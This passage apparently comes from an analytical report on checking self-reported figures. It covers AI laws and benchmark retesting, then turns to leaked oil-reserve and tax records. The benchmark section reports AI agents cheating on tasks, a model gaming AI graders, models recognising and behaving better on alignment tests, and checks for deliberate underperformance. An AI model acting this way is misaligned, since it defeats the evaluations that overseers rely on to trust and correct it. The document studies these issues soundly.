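Some proposals in the US Congress would use government evaluators instead. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills, none of which was law in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Developers can choose and dismiss a hired auditor, but they could not do so with these evaluators. However, evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share the staff's point of view, a risk psychologists have also described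 for financial auditors.

### Fines for false statements

California's law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Illinois has a similar ban, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can sue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the enforcement rules of the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical.

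These amounts are small for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. By the rule from the inspection game, a $1 million penalty would deter a false statement worth $50 million to a developer only if the chance of detection were at least 98 per cent. With a penalty the size of Shell's $120 million, a 29 per cent chance would be enough. A developer caught lying would probably also lose customers and staff, so it would lose more than the fine.

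The bans also cover only some subjects. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An inflated score on a coding test would usually be unrelated to such a risk. Illinois can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the National Law Review warns that this exposes companies to liability if their practices differ from their published commitments. Companies could easily reduce that exposure by publishing vaguer commitments.

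### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Securities law covers a wider range of figures, if they matter to investors. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must provide when it offers shares to the public. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's AI model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Investors then bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026).

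If Anthropic had posted the 90 per cent figure while it was still a private company, an investor who later sued for fraud would generally have had to prove that the company meant to deceive or was severely reckless. A buyer who sues over a prospectus needs to show only that the prospectus contained a material error or omission, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they made a reasonable investigation, so lawyers and bankers have a strong reason to ask for the records behind a number before it goes into the prospectus. This is probably also why SpaceX's share filing gave more careful figures for its data centres than Musk's post did.

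A prospectus also has to include unfavourable facts that a company would have little reason to volunteer in a post. For example, Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

So the 90 per cent figure is more credible than the same number on social media, but it is still self-reported. Anthropic acknowledges that it calculated several operating figures from internal data and that no third party verified them, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Outside accountants audit a company's annual accounts, but they do not normally audit numbers like this one. This difference may explain why the October filing included the code figure for September but not full financial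 results for the third quarter, which ended the same month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi, argues that 26 days was too little time to prepare those results to the standard of a prospectus. An amended filing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* repeated the code figure.

Infobae points out that the prospectus also does not define a "contribution", which could be a line of code, a single change or a set of changes. Suppose Claude makes 92 changes of 10 lines each and engineers make eight changes of 200 lines each. Claude has then written 92 per cent of the changes but only 37 per cent of the lines. The filing does not specify how much of Claude's code goes into use without further human editing, either. Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, so it has reason to prefer the definition that gives the highest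 share. An investor would struggle to prove a figure false when several definitions fit the wording.

Companies that have not sold shares to the public don't publish a prospectus. OpenAI has postponed its public share sale, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Its private investors can still sue if it defrauds them, but outsiders cannot read what it told them.

Securities law protects people only as investors. If a developer understated how much its model could help someone build a weapon, shareholders might sue after the share price fell, but someone injured by the weapon would need a different law. The Illinois ban on false statements does cover such dangers, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose reasonable tests missed a dangerous ability could therefore report that it had found none without breaking the ban,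 and the error would remain until someone tested the model again.

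## Retesting the capabilities that AI developers report

Outsiders can retest an AI model far more easily than they can re-measure an oil field. Once a developer sells access to a model, anyone can buy it, ask the model the same questions and compare the scores. If the developer publishes the weights, a tester can run the model on her own computers without the developer's cooperation. But two honest testers can get very different scores from what looks like the same model on the same test, so a retest score below the reported one does not prove that the developer exaggerated.

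### What a score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. According to *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, the score depends on the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method, and small changes to any of these could reorder the top five on most benchmarks. The settings include how long the model may reason before answering. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and any tools, such as web search or a place to run code.

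Changing the harness can move a score by about 30 points. In November 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests, tried OpenAI's new model GPT-6.2 Astra on one called ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with what the foundation calls a "provider adapter", according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The run with the adapter cost $4,100, compared with $24,200 for the run with the standard harness.

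The number of attempts matters as much. Suppose a test has 100 problems. A model always solves 10 of them, solves another 30 one time in five, and never solves the other 60. With one attempt at each problem, its expected score is

10 + 30 × 0.2 = 16 per cent.

Now suppose the developer allows eight attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance of solving each of the 30 harder problems rises to 1 − 0.8^8, or 0.83, and the score rises to about 35 per cent. If all eight attempts have to succeed, the score is about 10 per cent. Both scores are accurate, as is the 16 per cent for a single attempt. The highest is useful to someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a programmer with good automatic checks. Someone who has to act on the first answer should expect the single-attempt score.

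The developer also decides which of these results to publish, and under which model's name.

### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Most rival models scored around 2 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10 per cent.

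BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version of o3, said the released one was a different model, tuned for chat and smaller at every computing level offered. OpenAI had also let the December version use unusually large amounts of computing on each question. Epoch AI added that OpenAI might have used a better harness or a different set of problems, since the December set had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290.

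The change in problems alone probably can't explain the drop. If the larger set contained all 180 old problems, and the released model solved the same quarter of them (45) but none of the new ones, it would still have scored 15.5 per cent. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, the harness or the computing budget. Outsiders could not tell how much each contributed, because OpenAI never sold the December version.

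OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched the one Epoch AI later measured. The 25 per cent figure was therefore closer to true than false, though it relied on a convenient definition. It was the score OpenAI could get from a model in its own laboratory, but many people read it as the score of a product.

Epoch AI's independence also came into question. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not communicated this clearly enough. OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train models on them. Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems to itself so that independent tests remained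 possible. The score it published in April was well below OpenAI's, which suggests that the funding had not made Epoch AI lenient. That result cannot show whether OpenAI kept its promise about training.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

LMArena is a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the time. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417 (announcement quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). This rating put Maverick in second place.

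Meta had not released that version. On 8 April LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters, and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. According to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025), LMArena then ranked the released version 32nd, below models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of which had been available for some time.

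A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena, according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. The head of Meta's generative AI group denied rumours that the models had been trained on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not run the Llama team, and he may have had reasons to be harsh because he had just left to start a rival company. But his account fits what LMArena had already found, and it suggests that Meta also chose models selectively for other benchmarks.

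*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that Meta had tried many more versions than the public knew about. The researchers crawled LMArena's leaderboards and found 43 private Meta models, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the one for images. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the contest data, while 83 models with published weights had together received about 30 per cent. More data helps a developer learn what voters like. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena's co-founder Ion Stoica said the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis.

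Private testing can raise a rating even if no version is better than another. Suppose 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points too high, and the highest of seven about 14. LMArena can remove this error by collecting fresh votes on the winner, but that won't remove the effect of a style that voters prefer, even if the style makes the answers no more useful. A lift of 20 points means winning about 53 per cent of contests instead of half, which is too little to explain a fall from second place to 32nd, so most of that fall probably came from Meta's tuning.

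### Tests of the newest models

Developers' comparisons still mix different conditions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it reported that Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released eight days earlier, by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of Fable's cost per task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI ran Fable on its maximum reasoning setting but ran Astra on a different one, xhigh. Using the maximum setting should help Fable's score, but it also makes Fable look as expensive as possible.

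Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. If Fable had scored 50 per cent on the 113, full marks on the other nine would have raised its score by only 3.7 points.

Scores for a single model can also differ between sources. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra at 64.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published a higher score of 68.1 per cent for Astra with the release of Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable on a test of business workflows, so it included at least one comparison that it lost.

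Outside testers can at least use the same procedure for every model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Fable 5.2 first at its maximum setting. At the xhigh setting, Fable 5.2 tied with Astra at 62 on the company's index. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, also found the two models roughly level. These results support both developers' claims to have a leading model, but give much less support to either developer's claim to be clearly ahead.

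The choice of tasks can still determine which model ranks first. SemiAnalysis built a test called GDPx from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra came first despite being weak at software engineering. A buyer who mostly needs a model for software engineering would have reason to ignore that ranking.

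High scores also do not prove that a model can do a job. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met an average of 65 per cent of the grading criteria. None of the six models in a later round, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). METR, a Berkeley research group that evaluates AI models, found in March that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, according to its *Notes*.

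Outside measurements can be very imprecise too. METR estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its limit was. A developer's claim of either 8 or 50 hours would have been consistent with METR's result.

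Governments have also started to test models. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded the weights of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran them on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not supply a special version. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre is not neutral, and the commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. But anyone who suspects that it chose unfavourable settings can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

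Some outside tests measure things that developers seldom advertise. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, which includes how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Gray Swan reports that, across 25 scenarios, Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Yet thezvi, after collecting users' reactions, considers Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, even when the user wanted something else. Both accounts may be right, because 25 scenarios cover little of what people ask an agent to do, and Gray Swan's definition of cheating may not include this behaviour.

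### OpenAI's loss figures

Developers also publish measurements that nobody else can repeat. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of text, and the loss measures how badly it does this on text kept out of its training:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

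GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means the typical probability it gave the right token was 37 per cent. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40 per cent. The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47 per cent.

METR reanalysed the pretraining loss figures for 13 models by fitting two straight lines to them. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

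People who accept these numbers can still disagree about what caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once. On this view, the steep fall partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and need not mean that AI was speeding up the research. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation to a smaller extent.

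Nobody outside OpenAI can check the losses, because the test text is OpenAI's private code. Outsiders have to trust that none of it got into the training data and that OpenAI treated all the models alike. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi relays the concern that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so without a correction the earlier progress would look too slow and the later acceleration too large. But that change came long before February 2026 and could not have produced the bend by itself.

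With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same text and reported a loss of 0.819. It described its access as "a special case". Outsiders can compare the two companies' results, but they can't tell from Microsoft's result whether OpenAI measured its own models correctly.

Even accurate losses would be a poor proxy for what finished models can do, because developers train them further after pretraining. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and explained why limits on AI development should not depend on loss alone. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the figures behind this argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5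 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so training compute is an imperfect proxy too.

### A proof that anyone can check

A few claims about AI can be checked without trusting the developer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to its report, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized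 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein used his own computer checks to confirm both the original proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

A sceptic doesn't have to read all 17 million lines, only to confirm that the theorem at the end really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and that the checking program works. The statement of the theorem is short, and mathematicians everywhere use the same checking program. Prompts, harnesses and numbers of attempts make a benchmark score hard to interpret, but they don't affect whether a proof is valid. This one would be just as valid if Claude had failed 10,000 times before finding it.

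The proof contains no record of what it cost or of how many other problems Claude had tried without success. Those failures would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know how capable Claude is. Lean also can't show how much of the work was Alpöge's and how much was Claude's. Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge is an Anthropic employee, but is also the person best placed to know.

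Most claims about AI in science do not come with such a check. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. Capsids are protein shells that can carry gene therapies into cells, and Mythos 5.2 is the version of Fable 5.2 for approved users in biology and cybersecurity. To verify the result, a biologist would need to know which capsids Anthropic chose, how it defined accurate, and whether the structures could have been in the model's training data.

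### Unreleased models and recognised tests

Outsiders can retest only the models a developer lets them use, and the strongest are often not for sale. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and saw test scores for every model the company had built, including three that were better than any public one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models' scores made that argument hard to defend.

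Readers outside Anthropic can't check METR's conclusion in the same way, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Testers who get access before a release may also see a different model from the one customers get. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version related to Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Much the same problem arose with o3, whose headline score came from a different version than the one on sale. The released model matters more to a buyer, but the stronger version matters more to someone worried about what AI can do inside the company.

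A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 in which AI agents investigated 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Such a model could do its best on the capability tests and behave unusually well on the alignment tests. Both scores would be correct, and another tester would reproduce them with the same tasks, but the alignment score could be a bad guide to how the model acts when nobody is testing it. OpenAI expects models to get better at recognising tests as their losses fall. This also makes the low rates of cheating in Gray Swan's tracker harder to interpret, since a model that cheated only when it thought the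 task was real would produce the same rates.

The opposite risk is that a model deliberately does badly, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used another AI to check the model's written reasoning for signs of this and judged it unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The check did find many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Because OpenAI supplied those answers itself, the outside test still depended partly on the developer's word.

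## Leaked documents as evidence about official figures

People write internal documents for colleagues, so they usually have less reason to make a number look good than they would in a public declaration. But a leaked document may be forged or wrong, or the leaker may have withheld the page that explains it.

### The Niger uranium papers

In early 2003 Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme, and the United States and Britain did not believe it. Part of their evidence was a set of papers, apparently from the government of Niger, about a sale of uranium to Iraq. The United States gave the papers to the IAEA in February. On 7 March the agency's head told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic.

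The inspectors had compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the papers with those of genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The mistakes were obvious. Sources told Ensor (2003), in *Fake Iraq documents 'embarrassing' for U.S*, that the president's signature on one letter looked "childlike". Another letter was dated October 2000 but was on the paper of a 1980s military government, and the foreign minister who had supposedly signed it had left office more than ten years earlier. The sale itself was also implausible. A French-run consortium controlled both of Niger's uranium mines and tracked the uranium until it was on a ship, as Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* points out.

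State Department analysts thought by October 2002, months before the IAEA's announcement, that the papers were probably not authentic, but the CIA was slow to obtain and examine them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*. The CIA accepted the IAEA's finding four days after the announcement. Its memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), states that a foreign government had supplied the papers. An intelligence official told Ensor that the United States had passed them on with a warning that it did not know where they came from or who had handled them.

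Exposing the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never tried to buy uranium. The IAEA called these allegations unfounded and promised to follow up any other evidence. American officials said they had other evidence involving a different African country, though one admitted to Ensor that the evidence was slight.

### How to test a leaked document

Comparing a leaked letter with genuine ones is more useful for exposing a forgery than for confirming that the letter is real. The wrong letterhead can prove that a letter is false, but a forger could reproduce the right one by copying a real letter or, if they work inside the organisation, by using its templates.

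Provenance helps because it identifies who could have altered a document and what they might have gained. But leakers often need to stay anonymous, so a journalist may know the provenance while readers have to trust her.

Stronger evidence comes from details that no outsider could have known at the time. Suppose a leaked budget gives three unrelated figures, and the organisation later publishes the same three. If a forger had one chance in 30 of guessing each, the chance of guessing all three was one in 27,000. Multiplying the odds only works if the figures are unrelated, since someone who knows a company's revenue and costs can work out its profit. A forger could also take a genuine document and change only the number that matters, and the other details would still match.

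If someone has altered a number in a leaked document, a second copy from a different person can reveal the change. A second journalist who reads the same copy can confirm its contents, but will see the same altered number. Neither check shows whether the leaker held back a later memo that corrected the document. Even a genuine and complete document may contain a mistake by its author.

### OPEC's new oil

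In the 1980s, several OPEC members reported far larger oil reserves than before. In *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), Ali Hussain, a former OPEC researcher, lists one-year increases for five of them, totalling 237 billion barrels between 1984 and 1988. Most of the figures then did not change for years. ASPO, a group that expected world oil production to peak soon, gives the reserves before and after the increases in *Further Reflections on Middle East Reserves*. The table combines the two sources, in billions of barrels.

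| Country | Before | After | Increase | Later years with little or no change | Oil produced in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi (last two columns: all of the UAE) | 31 | 92 | 61 | 1987–95 | 6.7 |
| Iran | 49 | 93 | 44 | 1986–93 | 8.3 |
| Iraq | 47 | 100 | 53 | 1987–95 | 4.3 |
| Kuwait | 64 | 90 | 26 | 1991–2002 | 7.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 170 | 258 | 88 | 1991–97 | 20.9 |

Kuwait reported reserves of 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002. For that to be accurate, additions to reserves would have had to match production almost exactly each year. More likely, someone copied the old number into each new report.

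The jumps are usually explained by OPEC's production quotas, which it was setting partly according to each country's reserves. No one had found major new fields, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*. ASPO adds that after Kuwait announced 92 billion barrels in 1987, Abu Dhabi reported the same figure, Iran 93 billion and Iraq 100 billion. But whether these members were matching Kuwait depends on the dates, which differ between sources by a year or two. Hussain dates the UAE's and Iran's increases to 1986, before Kuwait's announcement.

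The rival explanation is that the earlier figures were too low. Western companies ran most of these fields until the 1970s and tended to estimate cautiously, and estimates often grow as engineers learn more about a field. At the time, Oil & Gas Journal's *SIX OPEC NATIONS HAVE 70.5% OF WORLD'S PROVEN OIL RESERVES* presented the increases as "revised estimates". Both explanations can be true, because a government that knew its old figure was too low had little reason to correct it until quotas depended on it.

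Outside evidence could not show whether OPEC's reserves had grown as reported. A study for the US Energy Department found that OPEC's production capacity had fallen by 36 per cent since 1979. An oil consultant told the Los Angeles Times that this contradicted the reports of growing reserves (*New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979*). But capacity is a poor proxy for reserves because it depends on wells and pipelines, and members had little use for spare ones when demand was weak. Saudi Arabia began to mothball 3.5 million barrels a day of capacity in 1988, the same year it reported its big increase in reserves. Outsiders would have needed data on each field to check the reserves, and the governments kept that data secret.

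### Kuwait's internal records

The Kuwaiti records that Petroleum Intelligence Weekly saw in 2006 appeared to be data of this kind. They listed reserves of 48 billion barrels, compared with the official 99 billion. Of the 24.2 billion barrels listed as fully proven, about 15 billion were in Burgan, the largest field.

The size of the discrepancy depends on what the official figure covers. By the industry's usual definitions, a company has at least a 90 per cent chance of recovering its proven reserves, an even chance of recovering its proven and probable reserves combined, and a 10 per cent chance of recovering those plus its possible reserves. The leaked total of 48 billion barrels covers both proven and non-proven oil. Kuwait's official figure did not distinguish between the categories, according to Resilience. If all 99 billion barrels were supposed to be proven, the fair comparison is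 with the leaked proven figure of 24 billion, about a quarter as much. If they included less certain oil, the fair comparison is with the full 48 billion, about half as much.

Kuwaiti officials objected that the leaked figure ignored undeveloped reservoirs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Such an omission could explain part of the gap. The American government's brief *Kuwait* (2011) describes a 2005–06 discovery in the north that added an estimated 20 to 25 billion barrels of heavy oil. If the leaked records left out all of it, including it would raise their total to at most 73 billion barrels, still 26 billion short of the official figure.

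The newsletter did not name its sources. Reuters and AFP repeated its account, so their stories don't count as a second source. ASPO put all the oil ever discovered in Kuwait at 84 billion barrels. The country had pumped 32 billion of those by 2004, leaving 52 billion. That is close to the leaked figure, but it supports the leak only if ASPO made its estimate without knowing about the newsletter's report.

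The denials were weaker than they first sounded. According to Dawn, the chairman of Kuwait Oil Company had no idea where the newsletter got its figure, but his own figure was 95 billion, 4 billion below the official one. The energy minister at the time called the report only a partial picture, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Kuwait trying to clarify oil reserves* (2006). He would be unlikely to describe a forgery that way, so his comment suggests that the records were real but incomplete.

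His successor promised in July 2006 to announce the true volume and support it with scientific studies and international certificates. A year later, opposition members of parliament forced a closed session on the subject. The acting oil minister told reporters afterwards that Kuwait had 100 billion barrels, but would not say whether all of them were proven. One member complained that the minister had given no concrete evidence, according to Oil Change International's *Kuwait* (2007).

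In 2010 a Kuwaiti newspaper reported that a comprehensive study had found at least 12 billion more barrels. OPEC listed Kuwait's reserves at 101.5 billion barrels that year and still listed the same figure in the early 2020s, although the country pumps nearly a billion barrels a year. The promised certificates would have been much better evidence than either the leak or the denials. Without them, the leak gives good reason to doubt the official figure but doesn't justify replacing it with 48 billion.

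### A cable about Saudi oil

A genuine leaked document can still contain a wrong number. In February 2011 the Guardian published American diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks, including one about a 2007 conversation with Sadad al-Husseini, a former head of exploration and production at the Saudi state oil company Aramco. According to the diplomat's account, Husseini thought Aramco might have overstated the country's reserves by 300 billion barrels.

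The claimed overstatement of 300 billion barrels cannot refer to proven reserves, because Saudi Arabia reported only about 260 billion barrels of those. The number appears to come from a total of 716 billion barrels mentioned at an oil conference, which included resources that might never become reserves. The day after the Guardian's story, Husseini's firm said that the cable badly misrepresented his views and confused resources with reserves. He had an obvious reason to distance himself from the cable, but the figures support the firm's claim that it confused the two.

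A better test came when Aramco prepared to sell shares to the public. From August 2016, more than 60 specialists from the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton built their own models of Saudi reservoirs from data on individual wells. In January 2019 the energy minister announced their result, which was slightly higher than the official figure.

This is strong evidence that Saudi Arabia's old figure of 170 billion was too low. The country pumped roughly 90 billion barrels between 1988 and 2016, so if the old figure had been right, only about 80 billion would have remained, less than a third of what the consultants found. The consultants worked for the Saudis and used Aramco's data, so their audit is not fully independent. But the data would have to contain enormous errors for the true total to be 80 billion. Saudi Arabia's 1980s jump therefore looks largely like a correction, even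 if quotas explain its timing. Kuwait has published no comparable audit, and the Saudi result does not show that Kuwait's jump was also a correction.

### Leaked customer lists as data

One internal document can test one figure, while a complete set of records can show how often people misreport, if the researcher knows how the people in the records differ from everyone else. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019) used two leaks in this way in *Tax Evasion and Inequality* to study tax returns in Norway, Sweden and Denmark.

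The larger leak came from Hervé Falciani, a systems engineer at HSBC's private bank in Switzerland, who copied the records of all 30,412 clients in 2007. He gave them to the French government, which shared them with other countries. The Scandinavian tax authorities tried to match every account linked to their countries with a tax return, and succeeded for about 90 per cent. In Denmark and Norway, 90 to 95 per cent of the account holders had not reported the income from their accounts. Alstadsæter and colleagues excluded people who claimed to live abroad and Norwegians who had declared their accounts, which left 520 households.

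They also matched 165 Norwegian and Swedish households to the Panama Papers, the leaked files of a law firm that set up shell companies. They added 8,233 households that had confessed to hidden wealth under tax amnesties. The table shows the percentage of households in each wealth group that appeared in each source.

| Position in the wealth distribution | HSBC | Panama Papers | Amnesties |
|---|---|---|---|
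| Between the top 10% and the top 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Between the top 1% and the top 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.83 |
| Between the top 0.1% and the top 0.05% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.94 | 1.19 | 13.77 |

Households in the top 0.01 per cent, with more than $44.5 million each, were about 13 times as likely to have a hidden HSBC account as those just inside the top 1 per cent. Those who hid money at HSBC kept about 40 per cent of their wealth there, whichever group they belonged to.

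Alstadsæter and colleagues estimated unpaid tax by combining these shares with an estimate of all the wealth in tax havens. They calculated that the top 0.01 per cent owned about half of the hidden wealth and evaded about 25 per cent of the tax they owed. Random tax audits had found that every wealth group evaded less than 5 per cent. Such audits include few very rich people, and auditors cannot easily see foreign accounts.

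The 25 per cent is much less certain than the pattern in the table. The top 0.01 per cent of the HSBC sample is about 1,060 households, so 0.94 per cent of them is only about ten. The total wealth in tax havens is itself an estimate. *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, a 2017 working paper by the same researchers (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman), had put evasion at the top at 30 per cent, with a lower bound of 15 per cent, which was still five times the average rate for the three countries.

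The calculation also assumes that HSBC's clients resembled other people with hidden wealth. Falciani took the whole client list, so he did not pick out the most scandalous names, but people who chose HSBC may have differed from those who chose other banks. Scandinavians held about 1 per cent of the wealth at HSBC and about 1 per cent of the foreign wealth in all Swiss banks, which suggests that they did not especially favour HSBC. These figures do not show whether HSBC's Scandinavian clients were as rich as other Scandinavian evaders. HSBC advertised in airports, so the wealthiest evaders may have preferred a more discreet bank, in which case the study understates evasion at the top. The amnesties provide a check because people entered that sample by confessing, whichever bank they had used, and the share still rises steeply with wealth.

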